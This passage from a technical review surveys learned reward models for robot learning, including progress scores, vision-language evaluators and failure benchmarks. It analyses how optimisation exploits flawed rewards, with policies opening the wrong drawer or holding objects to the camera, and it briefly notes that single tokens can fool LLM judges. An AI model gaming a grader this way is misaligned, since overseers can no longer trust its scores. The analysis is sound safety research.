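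However, a picture of the goal doesn't show the steps needed to reach it. In *Stage-Transition Dense Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained policies from scratch to pull, push and pick up a cube in simulation. With VIP's distance as the reward, the policies failed in all 50 test episodes of each task. The researchers were proposing a competing reward, and VIP may work better when the policy starts from demonstrations.

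### Progress from the order of frames

If a video shows someone completing a task, its later frames are usually closer to completion. Yang, Tjia and colleagues (2024), in *Rank2Reward*, use this to generate comparisons without asking anyone. They take two frames from the same video and treat the later one as the preferred frame in the Bradley–Terry model. A video of 100 frames provides 4,950 pairs. The network learns a score u for each picture, and the program converts it to a probability of progress over the starting frame, whose score it sets to 0:

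p_progress(o) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u(o))).

The reward is the logarithm of this probability. The videos don't need to include a record of the actions, and the reward can guide the robot long before it finishes the task.

But the network has learned only from successful videos, so its scores elsewhere can be far too high. In a small maze, the researchers found high scores in places that none of the 20 demonstrations had visited, and always moving towards a higher score didn't necessarily lead to the goal. They therefore added a classifier D that separates the video frames from the policy's pictures. With α as the weight of this term, the full reward is

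r(o) = log p_progress(o) + α[log D(o) − log(1 − D(o))].

In eight simulated tasks, Rank2Reward clearly beat the other methods on four, including hammering and opening a drawer, but a method that matches whole trajectories did better on two. On a real robot arm, Rank2Reward learned each of six tasks in under two hours. After training on a sweeping task, it left no objects on the table, while adversarial imitation without the progress score left 60% of them. The classifier is still sensitive to changes in the background.

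### A dropped block and a necessary detour

Both VIP and Rank2Reward assume that later frames in a video are closer to completing the task. Yang, Tjia and colleagues, who developed Rank2Reward, explicitly assume that every demonstration makes steady progress towards the goal.

Suppose the robot drops the block halfway to the plate, and the empty gripper continues along its usual path. In successful videos, the gripper's position is as good a guide to the order of the frames as the block's position, so the network may have learned to use only the gripper. If so, the score keeps rising after the drop. In recordings of a real robot, Yang, Chen and colleagues found that VIP and a related method called LIV kept giving high rewards after the robot dropped an object, even though the researchers had adapted both methods to the task with ten successful recordings.

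Adding videos in which the operator drops the block and recovers can make the problem worse. The frame with the block back on the table comes later than the frame with the block in the gripper, so the drop counts as progress in the training data. The training data for ReWiND, a reward model from 2025, include parts of successful videos played backwards, with progress labels that decrease over time. These clips give the network examples of lost progress, but they show the gripper carrying the block back rather than dropping it.

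A different error can occur when the task requires a detour. If a cup is on the plate, for example, the robot has to put the block down, remove the cup and pick the block up again. If every video shows this, the order of the frames correctly rewards putting the block down. If no video does, the robot has to leave a high-scoring position to finish the task. If p_progress is 0.8 with the block beside the cup and 0.5 back at the start, the progress term gives −0.22 per step beside the cup and −0.69 per step at the start. Spending 20 steps near the start would then reduce the total reward by 20 × (0.69 − 0.22) = 9.4 compared with staying beside the cup. Even if the finished task then has the maximum reward of 0 per step, the robot needs over 42 more steps to make up the loss. Potential-based shaping would avoid this penalty because the robot regains the lost potential when it brings the block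 back.

Many reward models learn to predict the fraction of the video that has passed, so the same picture can get different labels in different videos. If only some videos include a cup, a picture of the block on the table beside an empty plate might come at the start of one video, where its label is 0, and halfway through another, where its label is 0.5. In *SARM*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that in T-shirt folding, the same fully flattened shirt could have a progress label anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, depending on how long the operator had taken to flatten it.

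### Rewards divided into stages

SARM replaces elapsed time with stages that people mark in the videos. For the block, the stages might be reaching, carrying and releasing. If these take 30%, 50% and 20% of the time on average, a block that the gripper has just grasped always gets a progress label of 0.3, and one halfway through the carrying stage gets 0.55. One network predicts the stage and another predicts progress within it.

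The researchers used these scores to give more weight to useful parts of the demonstrations during behavioural cloning. The resulting policy folded a flattened T-shirt in 83% of trials and a crumpled one in 67%, compared with 8% and 0% for plain cloning. But they excluded videos with serious mistakes from the reward model's training, and they still measured progress within each stage by elapsed time.

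Several systems from 2026 deal with mistakes more directly. *ARM* (2026), for example, learns relative progress over short segments from three-way labels, so a setback and the recovery from it can receive different scores regardless of when they happen. It reports a 99.4% success rate in towel folding.

Stage-Transition Dense Reward (STDR), the system by Yang, Chen and colleagues, uses a vision-language model to divide expert videos into K stages, so nobody has to mark them by hand. If the robot is in stage k, counting from 0, and has completed a fraction p of it, the reward is

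r = k/K + p/K.

With three stages, a robot halfway through carrying the block earns 1/3 + 1/6 = 0.5. A separate network checks for a stable grasp before the reward can move past the grasping stage. Without this check, the robot often moved to the target with an empty gripper or dropped the object on the way. The system also returns to stage 0 if the pictures look too different from the expert videos. This can remove the reward after a drop, but it would also remove it during a necessary detour that the videos don't show.

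On the three cube tasks, STDR reached success rates of 96%, 94% and 63%. Hand-written rewards that used the simulator's state reached 96%, 93% and 96%, so the visual reward was much weaker for picking up the cube. STDR also gives a reward of 1 on success, apparently using the simulator's own success signal, which wouldn't be available on a real table. On the real robot, the researchers tested only how STDR scored recorded videos. STDR works best when the stages always come in the same order.

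Some tasks need a memory of earlier stages. If the robot has to put a block in a drawer and close it, the closed drawer looks the same whether or not the block is inside, and eighty pictures of success can't fix that. *RoboLongR* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward network with a memory of the whole episode. It also trains the network on videos with two segments swapped, such as opening the drawer, closing it and then placing the object, and sets the progress label to 0 from the first misplaced frame onwards. These labels can wrongly penalise a different order that would also work, or a successful recovery.

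RoboLongR checks its scores against a signal at the end of each episode that indicates whether the task succeeded. If three failed episodes in a row on a task each reach a score above 0.65, it lowers the scores for all three. It can't identify where each attempt went wrong, so this may also lower the scores for steps the robot did correctly.

On 18 long simulated tasks that were not in the reward model's training data, RoboLongR had an average success rate of 31.8%, compared with 7.8% for cloning alone and 22.6% for the best other method. On four real-robot tasks, it reached 57.5%, while the comparison method reached 25%.

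RoboLongR uses the progress score as the reward at every step and gives no bonus for finishing. Chen, Cao and colleagues acknowledge that this can favour long, unfinished attempts. Suppose a robot holds the block just above the plate, with a score of 0.9 per step and γ = 0.99. Holding it there for 500 steps gives a discounted return of 89.4, while finishing after 20 steps gives only about 16. The correction could lower the score if the robot repeatedly fails to finish. But if the robot waits until the last moment to let go, the episode counts as a success and triggers no correction.

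## Pretrained models as evaluators

Success classifiers and progress models must be trained on pictures or videos of the task or similar tasks. A network trained on captioned pictures from the web may already have learned what an object on a plate looks like. If it can measure how well an image fits a description, the user only has to describe the goal, for example "a red block on a blue plate".

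### Similarity between an image and a sentence

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of two networks trained on 400 million pictures and their captions. One turns a picture into a list of numbers, and the other turns a sentence into a list of the same length. Training adjusts both so that a picture's list is close to that of its own caption and far from those of other captions. Let s be the list for the current image and g the list for the goal sentence, each scaled to length 1. The reward is their cosine similarity:

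r(o) = s · g.

It is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular.

Rocamonde and colleagues used this reward in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) to train a simulated humanoid, with one sentence per pose. They also tried adding a second sentence that describes the scene without the goal, such as "a humanoid robot" for the goal "a humanoid robot kneeling". Let b be the list for this baseline sentence, and p the point closest to s on the line through b and g. The reward becomes

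r(o) = 1 − ½‖αp + (1 − α)s − g‖².

With α = 0, the reward is the cosine similarity again. With α = 1, it depends only on the position along the line, which removes differences that have nothing to do with kneeling. Suppose one image is 0.2 from the goal along the line and 0.8 away from the line because of an odd background. A second image shows a worse pose, 0.4 from the goal along the line, but is only 0.7 away from the line. Cosine similarity gives the worse pose a higher score, 0.675 compared with 0.66. With α = 1, the better pose scores higher, 0.98 compared with 0.92.

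The humanoid reliably learned five of eight poses, including kneeling, the splits and the lotus position. It never learned to cross its arms or stand on one leg. The researchers attributed the failures to known weaknesses of models like CLIP, such as poor spatial reasoning and difficulty with unfamiliar-looking simulated images. Larger versions of CLIP gave better rewards.

The block task depends on spatial relations. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLM-AR3L*, tested a smaller CLIP on ten simulated tasks. For each task, they took 100 pairs of images, with one image in each pair closer to the goal, and counted how often CLIP rated that image as more similar to the goal sentence. Guessing would give 50. CLIP was right for 67 pairs in a pole-balancing task and for between 47 and 64 in eight others. For opening a drawer, it was right for only 7, so it nearly always rated the image further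 from the goal as the better match.

### Comparisons labelled by a model

Newer vision-language models can take two images and a question and write an answer. RL-VLM-F (Yufei Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses such a model in place of the person in Christiano and colleagues' training loop. It shows the model pairs of images from the policy's experience, asks which is closer to the written goal, and trains a reward network on the answers with the Bradley–Terry loss.

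The model's answers don't all have to be right. If it picks the better image 80% of the time and its mistakes are random, the fitted score difference is about ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, which still favours the better image. But a mistake that the model makes consistently goes into the reward unchanged. On Chen and colleagues' pairs, Gemini 2.0 Flash was right 70% to 91% of the time, depending on the task, while Gemma 3 12B, a smaller model, was right 50% to 54% of the time. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better.

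A reward network that scores single images can't express some tasks, however good the labels are. In one of Chen and colleagues' test environments, the agent must keep moving clockwise around a ring. The score can't rise with every clockwise step, because the steps eventually lead back to the starting position. Agents trained with a score for each position failed at this task.

VLM-AR3L therefore trains a second network on the same labels to output the probability that the first of two images is better. During training, the program compares the current image with the one from 16 steps earlier, in both orders. The reward is 1 if the output is above 0.52 with the current image first and below 0.48 with the earlier image first. If the network rates the earlier image as better in both orders, the reward is −1, and otherwise it is 0. For example, outputs of 0.60 with the current image first and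 0.55 with the earlier image first give a reward of 0, because the network rated whichever image came first as better. VLM-AR3L averages this relative reward with an ordinary score for the current image.

On six control and robot tasks, both RL-VLM-F and VLM-AR3L reached 100% success. The two methods differed on four tasks in Minecraft.

| Reward | Fight a spider | Milk a cow | Shear a sheep | Hunt a cow |
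|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | 59% | 37% | 40% | 2% |
| RL-VLM-F | 53% | 50% | 47% | 29% |
| VLM-AR3L | 85% | 95% | 70% | 52% |
| Hand-written dense reward | 99% | 38% | 67% | 58% |

These results come from the best checkpoint of three training runs, with five episodes each, and they varied widely between runs. Chen and colleagues also ran the competing methods themselves. Even so, the large difference on milking the cow suggests that the hand-written reward for that task was poor.

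Asking the vision-language model for a verdict at every step, instead of training a network on its answers, used more computation and gave worse policies. This is probably because the network averages out some of the noise in the individual answers.

Relative rewards have a weakness of their own. If the network notices 90% of gains but only 50% of losses, an agent that picks the block up and puts it back earns an average of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 per cycle. Potential-based shaping avoids this, because its gains and losses cancel. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* passes the learned score u through a function that limits it to between 0 and 1, and sets the potential to

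Φ = 0.9 / (1 + exp(−u)),

or 0 in terminal states. Reaching the goal earns 1 and loses at most 0.9 of potential, so the last step always has a positive reward. Because wrong labels can then only slow learning, the researchers can use small, cheap models. The method still needs a separate signal for success.

The same paper describes a comparison by Klissarov and others (2025) of several ways to get rewards from language models. Learning a reward from the model's preferences worked best, though the rewards were noisy and sometimes encouraged unwanted behaviour. Similarity scores matched the true objectives poorly, and asking the model directly for a number missed distinctions that mattered in more complex environments.

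### Models trained to score robots

General vision-language models have seen few videos of robots failing. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, therefore trained models specifically to score robot videos. The model receives a video and an instruction and gives the final result a grade from 1 to 5:

- 1: no change that helps with the task
- 2: a small but insufficient change
- 3: good progress, but major requirements not met
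- 4: one minor requirement missing
- 5: everything done

They chose five grades after an experiment in simulation, where policies trained faster with a learned progress score than with a learned yes-or-no judgement. Five grades worked about as well as a continuous score and are easier for people to assign consistently.

Most of the videos come from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of about a million demonstrations on 22 kinds of robot. Nearly all of these succeed, so the researchers made failures from them. They kept the video and had language models write a different instruction, so a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes partial progress for "place pepper in the shelf" and a complete failure for "clean the pot on the stove". They also cut videos short while keeping the original instruction. Another model then checked each new example against the grading scale and rejected doubtful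 ones. The full training set of 45,072 examples also includes real failures from RoboArena, a project in which people compare robot policies and score the attempts.

They tested the model on 2,831 further examples that people had checked, and measured the average distance between the model's grade and the correct one. If all five grades were equally common, always answering 3 would give an average error of 1.2.

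| Model | Average error, all examples | Average error, RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, before training on robot videos | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |

RoboReward 8B was the best of 22 models, but many of the failure examples in the test set were produced by the same procedure as those in its training data. On RoboArena, which contains real robot failures, training reduced the error only from 0.847 to 0.768.

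Lee and colleagues then used the grades to train a real robot arm on two tasks that the reward model had not seen. The arm started with a policy learned from demonstrations and received one reward at the end of each attempt.

| Source of the reward | Put a toy monkey on a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
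| A person | 75% | 90% |

With 20 trials per result, the drawer figures for RoboReward and the person are too close to tell apart. RoboReward's advantage over Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 is clearer, particularly on the first task. The robot learned substantially from a written instruction and a general-purpose evaluator, but the person's judgement was still better.

Robometer, another model from 2026, uses one vision-language network to predict three things: progress at each frame, whether the task is complete at each frame, and which of two videos is better. Its training data contains more than a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot, including failed and clumsy attempts. Comparing videos makes these attempts easier to use, because it is easier to tell that another attempt was better than to say what percentage of the task a robot had completed when it knocked a block under the table.

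### The questions a score can answer

The outputs of these models are all called rewards, but they measure different things. Liang and colleagues sort 114 evaluators by what each one measures. Suppose the robot drops the red block halfway to the plate, and that it usually picks dropped blocks up again. Accurate outputs just before and after the drop might be as follows.

| Question | Before the drop | After the drop |
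|---|---|---|
| Is the task done? | No | No |
| How far along is it? | 50% | 20% |
| Which moment is better? | This one | |
| How many seconds remain? | 5 | 9 |
| What return is expected? | 0.95 | 0.90 |

RoboReward answers the first question with grades instead of yes or no. Models such as VIP and ReWiND answer the second, and RL-VLM-F and VLM-AR3L learn from answers to the third. Robometer answers all three with separate outputs. The last two rows depend on which policy is controlling the robot. A slower policy needs more time from the same position, and a policy that can't pick up dropped blocks has an expected return near 0 after a drop. The value function in π∗0.6 depends on the policy in this way.

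The question to ask a pretrained model depends on how its answer will be used. Choosing the best of ten recordings requires only their order. Deciding whether a person should step in requires an estimate of whether the robot can still recover. A reward at every step has to reflect each change correctly, because the policy is trained to increase that reward.

### Twenty-seven evaluators on real failures

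The usual test of a progress model measures the correlation between its score and elapsed time in videos of successful attempts. A program that ignores the images and outputs the fraction of the video that has passed gets a perfect 1.000. Liang and colleagues therefore built RRM-Bench-1K, a set of 1,117 videos of real robots performing 52 tasks. Learned policies controlled the robots, so the failures occurred naturally. People marked when each part of a task was completed, failed or undone, and a program turned the marks into a reference score that falls when the robot loses progress.

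They tested 19 specialised robot evaluators, seven general vision-language models and one model that outputs probabilities over fixed answers. For each second in which the reference score changed, they checked whether the evaluator's score moved in the same direction. The reference rose in 90.2% of these seconds, so falls are harder to detect. Recall is the share of real falls that an evaluator detects, and precision is the share of its reported falls that are real. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

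| Evaluator, with one camera | Correlation with elapsed time | Ranking of final results | Recall of falls | Precision on falls | F1 on falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time only | 1.000 | 0 | 0% | – | 0 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.807 | 0.314 | 4% | 21% | 0.072 |
| Robometer 4B | 0.832 | 0.473 | 26% | 18% | 0.214 |
| Flora-Rewarder 27B | 0.915 | 0.572 | 47% | 17% | 0.252 |
| VLAC-Cut 30B | 0.695 | 0.261 | 27% | 28% | 0.272 |
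| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.929 | 0.646 | 24% | 70% | 0.354 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.898 | 0.695 | 24% | 74% | 0.366 |

The third column is a rank correlation between final scores and how much of the task the robots had completed. The two general models in the table received all the sampled frames of a video at once. When GPT-6.1 Sol instead compared two neighbouring frames at a time, it found 36% of the falls, but its precision dropped to 33%.

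No evaluator beat elapsed time on the usual measure, and none detected falls reliably. The test is somewhat unfair to RoboReward, which was built to grade finished attempts. Because it has only five grades, its score stayed the same in 73% of the seconds tested, and each of those seconds counted as a miss.

The models were better at judging finished attempts. When the researchers kept the 10% of attempts to which each model gave the highest final scores, complete successes made up 100% of Robometer's selection, 93% of RoboReward's and 87% of GPT-6.1 Sol's, compared with an expected 47% of a random selection. A company could therefore use any of these models to pick good recordings for behavioural cloning, even though they score attempts in progress poorly.

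The evaluators also differed in how often they accepted failures in which the robot made the right movements without the right effect, or broke a condition in the instruction. A failure counted as accepted if its final score reached the median for successful attempts at the same task. Of 34 such failures, Flora-Rewarder accepted 3%, GPT-6.1 Sol 6% and Robometer 9%. VLAC-Cut accepted 50%, although it was the best specialised model at detecting falls from one camera.

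#### Dropped objects and wrong places

A dropped object looks like a setback, and every general model's score fell more often after drops than it did overall. When the robot puts an object in the wrong place, it still grasps, carries and releases it normally, so the mistake looks like success. The general models' scores fell hardly more often after these mistakes than at any other time. In one video, the robot put a product in the wrong basket and Claude Opus 5.5's score rose to 100%. Robometer responded to wrong placements more often, but no specialised model detected more than half of them.

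The test included only 54 of these falls, and the 66 falls in which the robot lost a completed part of the task came from just seven attempts. Robometer detected 55% of those 66, VLAC-Cut 15% and RoboReward none. In one of the seven attempts, the robot put books on a shelf and then knocked the shelf over. Five of the nine evaluators plotted for this video lowered their scores to nearly zero, but two ended with higher scores than before. These examples show that the errors happen, but there are too few to compare models precisely.

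Many evaluators seem to have learned to raise their scores as time passes. The researchers compared each evaluator's scores with elapsed time and with the reference on 131 attempts that included a setback or never finished. Robometer's score was closer to elapsed time than to the reference in 75% of these attempts, and GPT-6.1 Sol's in 39%.

#### When the camera doesn't show the result

About a third of the videos show only part of the evidence needed to judge the task. Accuracy fell for 24 of 26 evaluators when they were given a partial view instead of a complete view of the same attempt. In one successful attempt, the robot put a bottle opener in a drawer and closed it. Claude Opus 5.5 gave a final score of 100% from the front camera and 4% from the wrist camera, which didn't show the opener going in.

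The overhead camera's visibility problem recurs here. None of the 27 evaluators had a way to answer that the picture doesn't show enough, as a careful person would. This was partly because the researchers' instructions for comparing neighbouring frames allowed only "closer" or "further", so a general model had to guess even when the view showed nothing relevant. Six of the seven models then answered "closer" in 55% to 99% of cases. When they scored whole videos, their scores barely changed on such views. Flat scores are a sensible response, but a reward program can't distinguish them from the scores of a robot that is making no progress.

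More cameras helped some models. On attempts recorded by three cameras, GPT-6.1 Sol's F1 on falls rose from 0.348 to 0.514 when it compared neighbouring moments using all the views. Flora-Rewarder, which received the views as tiles in one picture, didn't improve.

### The case for recording bad behaviour

Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, argue that reward models rate robot behaviour too highly because they learn from too few real failures. Laboratories avoid dangerous behaviour because it can damage robots, and they usually discard failed attempts because behavioural cloning needs good ones.

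One test on RoboArena videos measured how often three evaluators ranked two attempts in the same order as a person. The evaluators were ReWiND, which learns about failure from altered videos of successes; GVL, which used GPT-5 to estimate progress; and Robo-Dopamine, a vision-language model trained to judge progress between images. The evaluators agreed with people 72% to 77% of the time on picking up and placing objects, but only 52% to 62% of the time on using tools, where guessing would give 50%. In one video, a robot pouring nuts onto a plate spilled some outside it, but the scores from GVL and ReWiND kept rising.

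Tian and colleagues then gave GVL examples of failure without retraining it. Written descriptions of common failures made little difference. Adding pictures from real failures improved agreement by about 8% on simple tasks but didn't help with tool use. Adding step-by-step scores for the failures improved agreement by about 10%, even on pouring and tool use. The gain could be smaller on a new task, because the failures came from the same tasks as the test videos and the researchers used human preferences from the same evaluation to help choose the scores.

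Tian and colleagues argue that although vision-language models have already seen plenty of accidents on the web, web videos rarely show how a person would judge a particular robot's mistake. They also argue that missing information, such as touch and sound, can't explain all the evaluators' errors, because people judge the same behaviour well without measurements of force. But a person watching the robot may see more than the cameras do, and Liang and colleagues' results show how much a missing view matters.

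Having an evaluator report its own uncertainty is also not enough. Tian and colleagues point out that nobody can measure how often a model wrongly accepts failures if the data contain only successes. They see more promise in combining learned rewards with formal rules, although such rules have been hard to extend to open-ended tasks.

An experiment in *RoboReward* partly supports their position. When Lee and colleagues removed the artificial failures from the 4B model's training data, its average error over all test examples rose from 0.845 to 1.450. On the real failures from RoboArena, the error stayed about the same, at 0.797 without the artificial failures and 0.806 with them. Training on failures made by changing the instruction or cutting the video therefore taught the model to recognise failures made in those ways, but did not measurably help with real ones such as spilled nuts and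 bad grasps. However, the artificial failures covered many more kinds of robot than RoboArena, which uses only one.

Training on real failures alone may not be enough either. Robometer and VLAC-Cut were both trained on them and still missed about three quarters of the falls in RRM-Bench-1K. The general models GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 had better F1 scores than either. The labels probably matter as much as the videos, because a model learns little from a recording of a block in the wrong place if the label gives only the elapsed time.

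### Grading text against a rubric

Language models can evaluate text in a similar way. Asking for a single grade leaves the criteria unspecified, so developers often give the model a rubric that lists them separately. For a letter of apology, a rubric might give 4 points for admitting the mistake, 3 for explaining how the writer will put it right and 1 for staying under 200 words. It might also subtract 5 points for blaming the recipient. The reward is the total divided by the 8 points available. A letter that meets the first two criteria and doesn't blame the recipient, but is too long, scores 7/8 = 0.875. If it also blames the recipient, it scores 2/8 = 0.25.

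This divides one hard recognition problem into smaller ones. A program can count the words, and a language model can judge more consistently whether the writer admits the mistake than whether the apology is good. But the criteria can still omit something important, so a cold, formulaic letter could meet all of them. Someone also has to decide how many points each criterion is worth, just as the designer of the block task had to choose a penalty for the glass.

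HealthBench, which OpenAI published in May 2025, contains 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 rubric criteria written by 262 physicians. GPT-4.1 grades whether an answer meets each criterion. OpenAI compared these grades with physicians' grades on a subset of the criteria. In five of seven subject areas, GPT-4.1's grades agreed with the physicians' better than the average physician's did. PaperBench, another OpenAI project from 2025, grades attempts to reproduce machine learning research. Its best automatic grader reached an F1 of 0.83 against human grading.

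Such agreement can still be too low to separate similar answers. Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, the grader is right about each one 90% of the time, and its mistakes are independent. If one answer meets six criteria and another meets five, the grader ranks them in the wrong order about 16% of the time and gives them equal scores about 24% of the time. Averaging several gradings helps if the mistakes are random, but not if the grader makes the same mistake each time.

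Some of these repeated mistakes are easy to trigger. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Zhao and colleagues asked language models whether answers matched a reference solution. The models often accepted replies containing only a colon or an opening phrase such as "Thought process:". People almost never write answers like these, so measuring agreement on ordinary answers wouldn't reveal the problem.

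## What optimisation does to a learned reward

A reward model's accuracy is measured on the behaviour in its test set, but training changes how the policy behaves. Suppose a reward model for the block task is right on 999 of 1,000 test clips. In the remaining clip, the arm holds the block so close to the camera that the picture shows a large red square inside a rim of blue. The true reward is 0, but the model gives it 2, compared with 1 for a block on the plate. The average error is 0.002, yet the policy with the highest learned reward holds the block up to the camera in every episode.

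Regret measures the effect of such a mistake as the best possible policy's expected true return minus the trained policy's. Here it is 1, the maximum. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a general result of this kind by Fluri and others (2025), who showed that a low training error does not guarantee low regret.

Let ε be the learned reward's average error on the data, and suppose every possible trajectory makes up at least a share δ of the data. The error on any one trajectory is then at most ε/δ. The learned reward may be too high by this much for the trained policy and too low by this much for the best policy, so the regret is at most 2ε/δ. For a given δ, a small enough ε guarantees low regret. But for any fixed ε, an outcome can be so rare in the data that the model is badly wrong about it while its average error stays within ε. In the example, the bound is 2 × 0.002/0.001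 = 4, which guarantees nothing. With camera images, most possible trajectories never appear in the data, so δ is 0.

### The optimum under a KL penalty

RLHF usually penalises a policy for moving too far from its starting version, π₀. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(τ) log[π(τ)/π₀(τ)], summed over all trajectories τ.

The divergence of π from π₀ is 0 if the two policies behave identically, and it grows as π puts more probability on trajectories that were rare under π₀. If training raises a policy's success rate from 20% to 80% and changes nothing else, the divergence is 0.8 × log 4 + 0.2 × log ¼ = 0.83 nats, using the natural logarithm.

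Training with a penalty of strength β maximises

J(π) = Σ π(τ)r(τ) − β KL(π‖π₀).

The best policy has the same form as the one given earlier for RLHF, with trajectories in place of responses. To derive it, define

π*(τ) = π₀(τ) exp(r(τ)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(τ) = β log[π*(τ)/π₀(τ)] + β log Z. Substituting this into J, the terms with π₀ cancel and leave

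J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*).

A KL divergence is never negative and is 0 only when the two distributions are equal, so the maximum is at π = π*. The optimal policy therefore multiplies the probability of each trajectory by exp(r/β) and rescales. A small β means strong optimisation.

The formula is exact when the policy can choose freely among trajectories, as a language model can when it writes text. For robots it is an approximation, because a robot can't choose how a dropped block bounces, and training may also stop short of the optimum.

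### The wrong drawer

Luo and colleagues used this formula to study a failure that two common checks miss: whether the reward model separates successes from failures, and whether the policy succeeds more often after training.

In the main task, a simulated arm has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer starts partly open. If the arm pulls that drawer more than 20 mm further and the task fails, the attempt counts as a wrong-object failure. The starting policy, trained on demonstrations, succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and had wrong-object failures in another 14.1%.

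The researchers then trained the policy on 5,040 attempts per run. The reward was the probability that the task was done, as estimated by Robometer from eight video frames. As a control, they trained the same policy in the same way, but used the drawer's true opening, taken from the simulator, as the reward. They tested each trained policy on 512 starting conditions. The table shows changes in percentage points.

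| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong-object failures | Upper drawer opened, whatever the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 | +15.7 |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 | +11.6 | +14.7 |
| Robometer with its published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 | +15.0 |
| True opening of the middle drawer | +13.9 | +1.6 | +5.0 |

With Robometer as the reward, the policy learned to open the wrong drawer about as fast as it learned to open the right one. The success rate alone would hide this and make Robometer appear to have worked. The comparison with the true reward shows that the optimiser and the task didn't cause the problem. Across eight runs with each reward, including a later repetition, wrong-object failures rose by at least 7.4 points with Robometer and by at most 4.1 points with the true reward.

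The policies behaved similarly on a real robot arm without further training, in 120 trials per condition. Wrong-object failures rose from 8.3% with the starting policy to 24.2% after training on Robometer, compared with 10.0% after training on the true reward. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and 20.0% with the true reward. The 95% interval for the difference in wrong-object failures runs from 4 to 25 points, so the direction of the difference is more certain than its size.

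### Why the accuracy looked good

Researchers often use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well a score separates successes from failures. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

On the starting policy's attempts, Robometer's AUROC was .850. Between successes and wrong-object failures alone, it was only .539. The overall figure is an average over the two kinds of failure, weighted by how common they are. The 424 failures consisted of 72 wrong-object failures and 352 others, and for those others the AUROC was .914:

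(72/424) × .539 + (352/424) × .914 = .850.

Even if Robometer had scored every wrong-object failure above every success, the overall AUROC would still have been .76. Most of the other failures made little progress, so they were easy to recognise.

Luo and colleagues also rescored stored videos with different instructions. With "pick up the cup", the scores fell almost to zero, so Robometer's scores do depend on the kind of task. But with "open the top drawer", attempts that opened the middle drawer averaged .75, higher than the .68 that successful openings of the middle drawer had averaged under the correct instruction. Attempts that pulled the top drawer averaged only .60. Robometer apparently didn't match the word "top" or "middle" to a particular drawer.

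### Which outcomes become more common

The formula for π* explains why a reward can increase successes and wrong-object failures together. When β is large, exp(r/β) is approximately 1 + r/β. If an outcome starts with share p₀ and mean reward m, and the mean over all attempts is M, its new share is approximately

p₀ × [1 + (m − M)/β].

An outcome therefore becomes more common when its mean reward is above the overall mean, even if it scores no higher than success. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* derives the same condition for flattering answers.

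Robometer gave successes an average score of .64, wrong-object failures .61 and all attempts together .32, so the remaining 68.7% of attempts must have averaged about .18. The calculation below assumes that every attempt gets its group's mean score and that β = 0.5.

| Outcome | Starting share | Score | exp(score/0.5) | Share × factor | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | .64 | 3.60 | 0.619 | 30% |
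| Wrong-object failure | 14.1% | .61 | 3.39 | 0.478 | 23% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | .18 | 1.43 | 0.985 | 47% |

The measured shares after training were about 27% for success and 25% for wrong-object failures. We chose β to give a change of roughly the right size, so the useful result is that both shares rise while the share of other failures falls. Training on the true reward also produced slightly more wrong-object failures than Luo and colleagues predicted with their own version of this calculation. Reweighting only changes how often the policy does things it already does, while real training also creates new behaviour.

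Stronger optimisation can have a different effect. Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with another drawer layout and a starting policy that had already trained on both reward models. Robometer scored this policy's wrong-object failures .70 and its successes .63. The next table uses the same calculation for both policies, and each cell gives the shares of success, wrong-object failure and other failure.

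| Strength of optimisation | Wrong drawer scores slightly lower than success | Wrong drawer scores higher than success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17%, 14%, 69% | 23%, 17%, 60% |
| β = 0.5 | 30%, 23%, 47% | 36%, 30%, 35% |
| β = 0.1 | 61%, 37%, 2% | 40%, 59%, 1% |
| β = 0.01 | 96%, 4%, 0% | 0%, 100%, 0% |

In the last column, success rises at first because the easy failures disappear, then falls to almost nothing. In the middle column, success keeps rising, but wrong-object failures more than double before they decline. Actual scores vary within each group, so under strong optimisation the result depends mainly on which group has the very highest scores.

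Luo and colleagues observed the fall in success in a restricted version of the drawer task. The policy stayed fixed, and training could change only which of 24 random noise patterns was fed into it. In one run with Robometer, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64, while wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54.

### A prediction made before training

A second task tested whether the rule could predict trouble. The robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby that was either blue or nearly the same red. The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position, so when it stacked the decoy, it would otherwise usually have stacked the correct cube rather than fumbled. The relevant comparison was therefore between the scores for wrong and correct stacks, rather than between the scores for wrong stacks and the overall mean.

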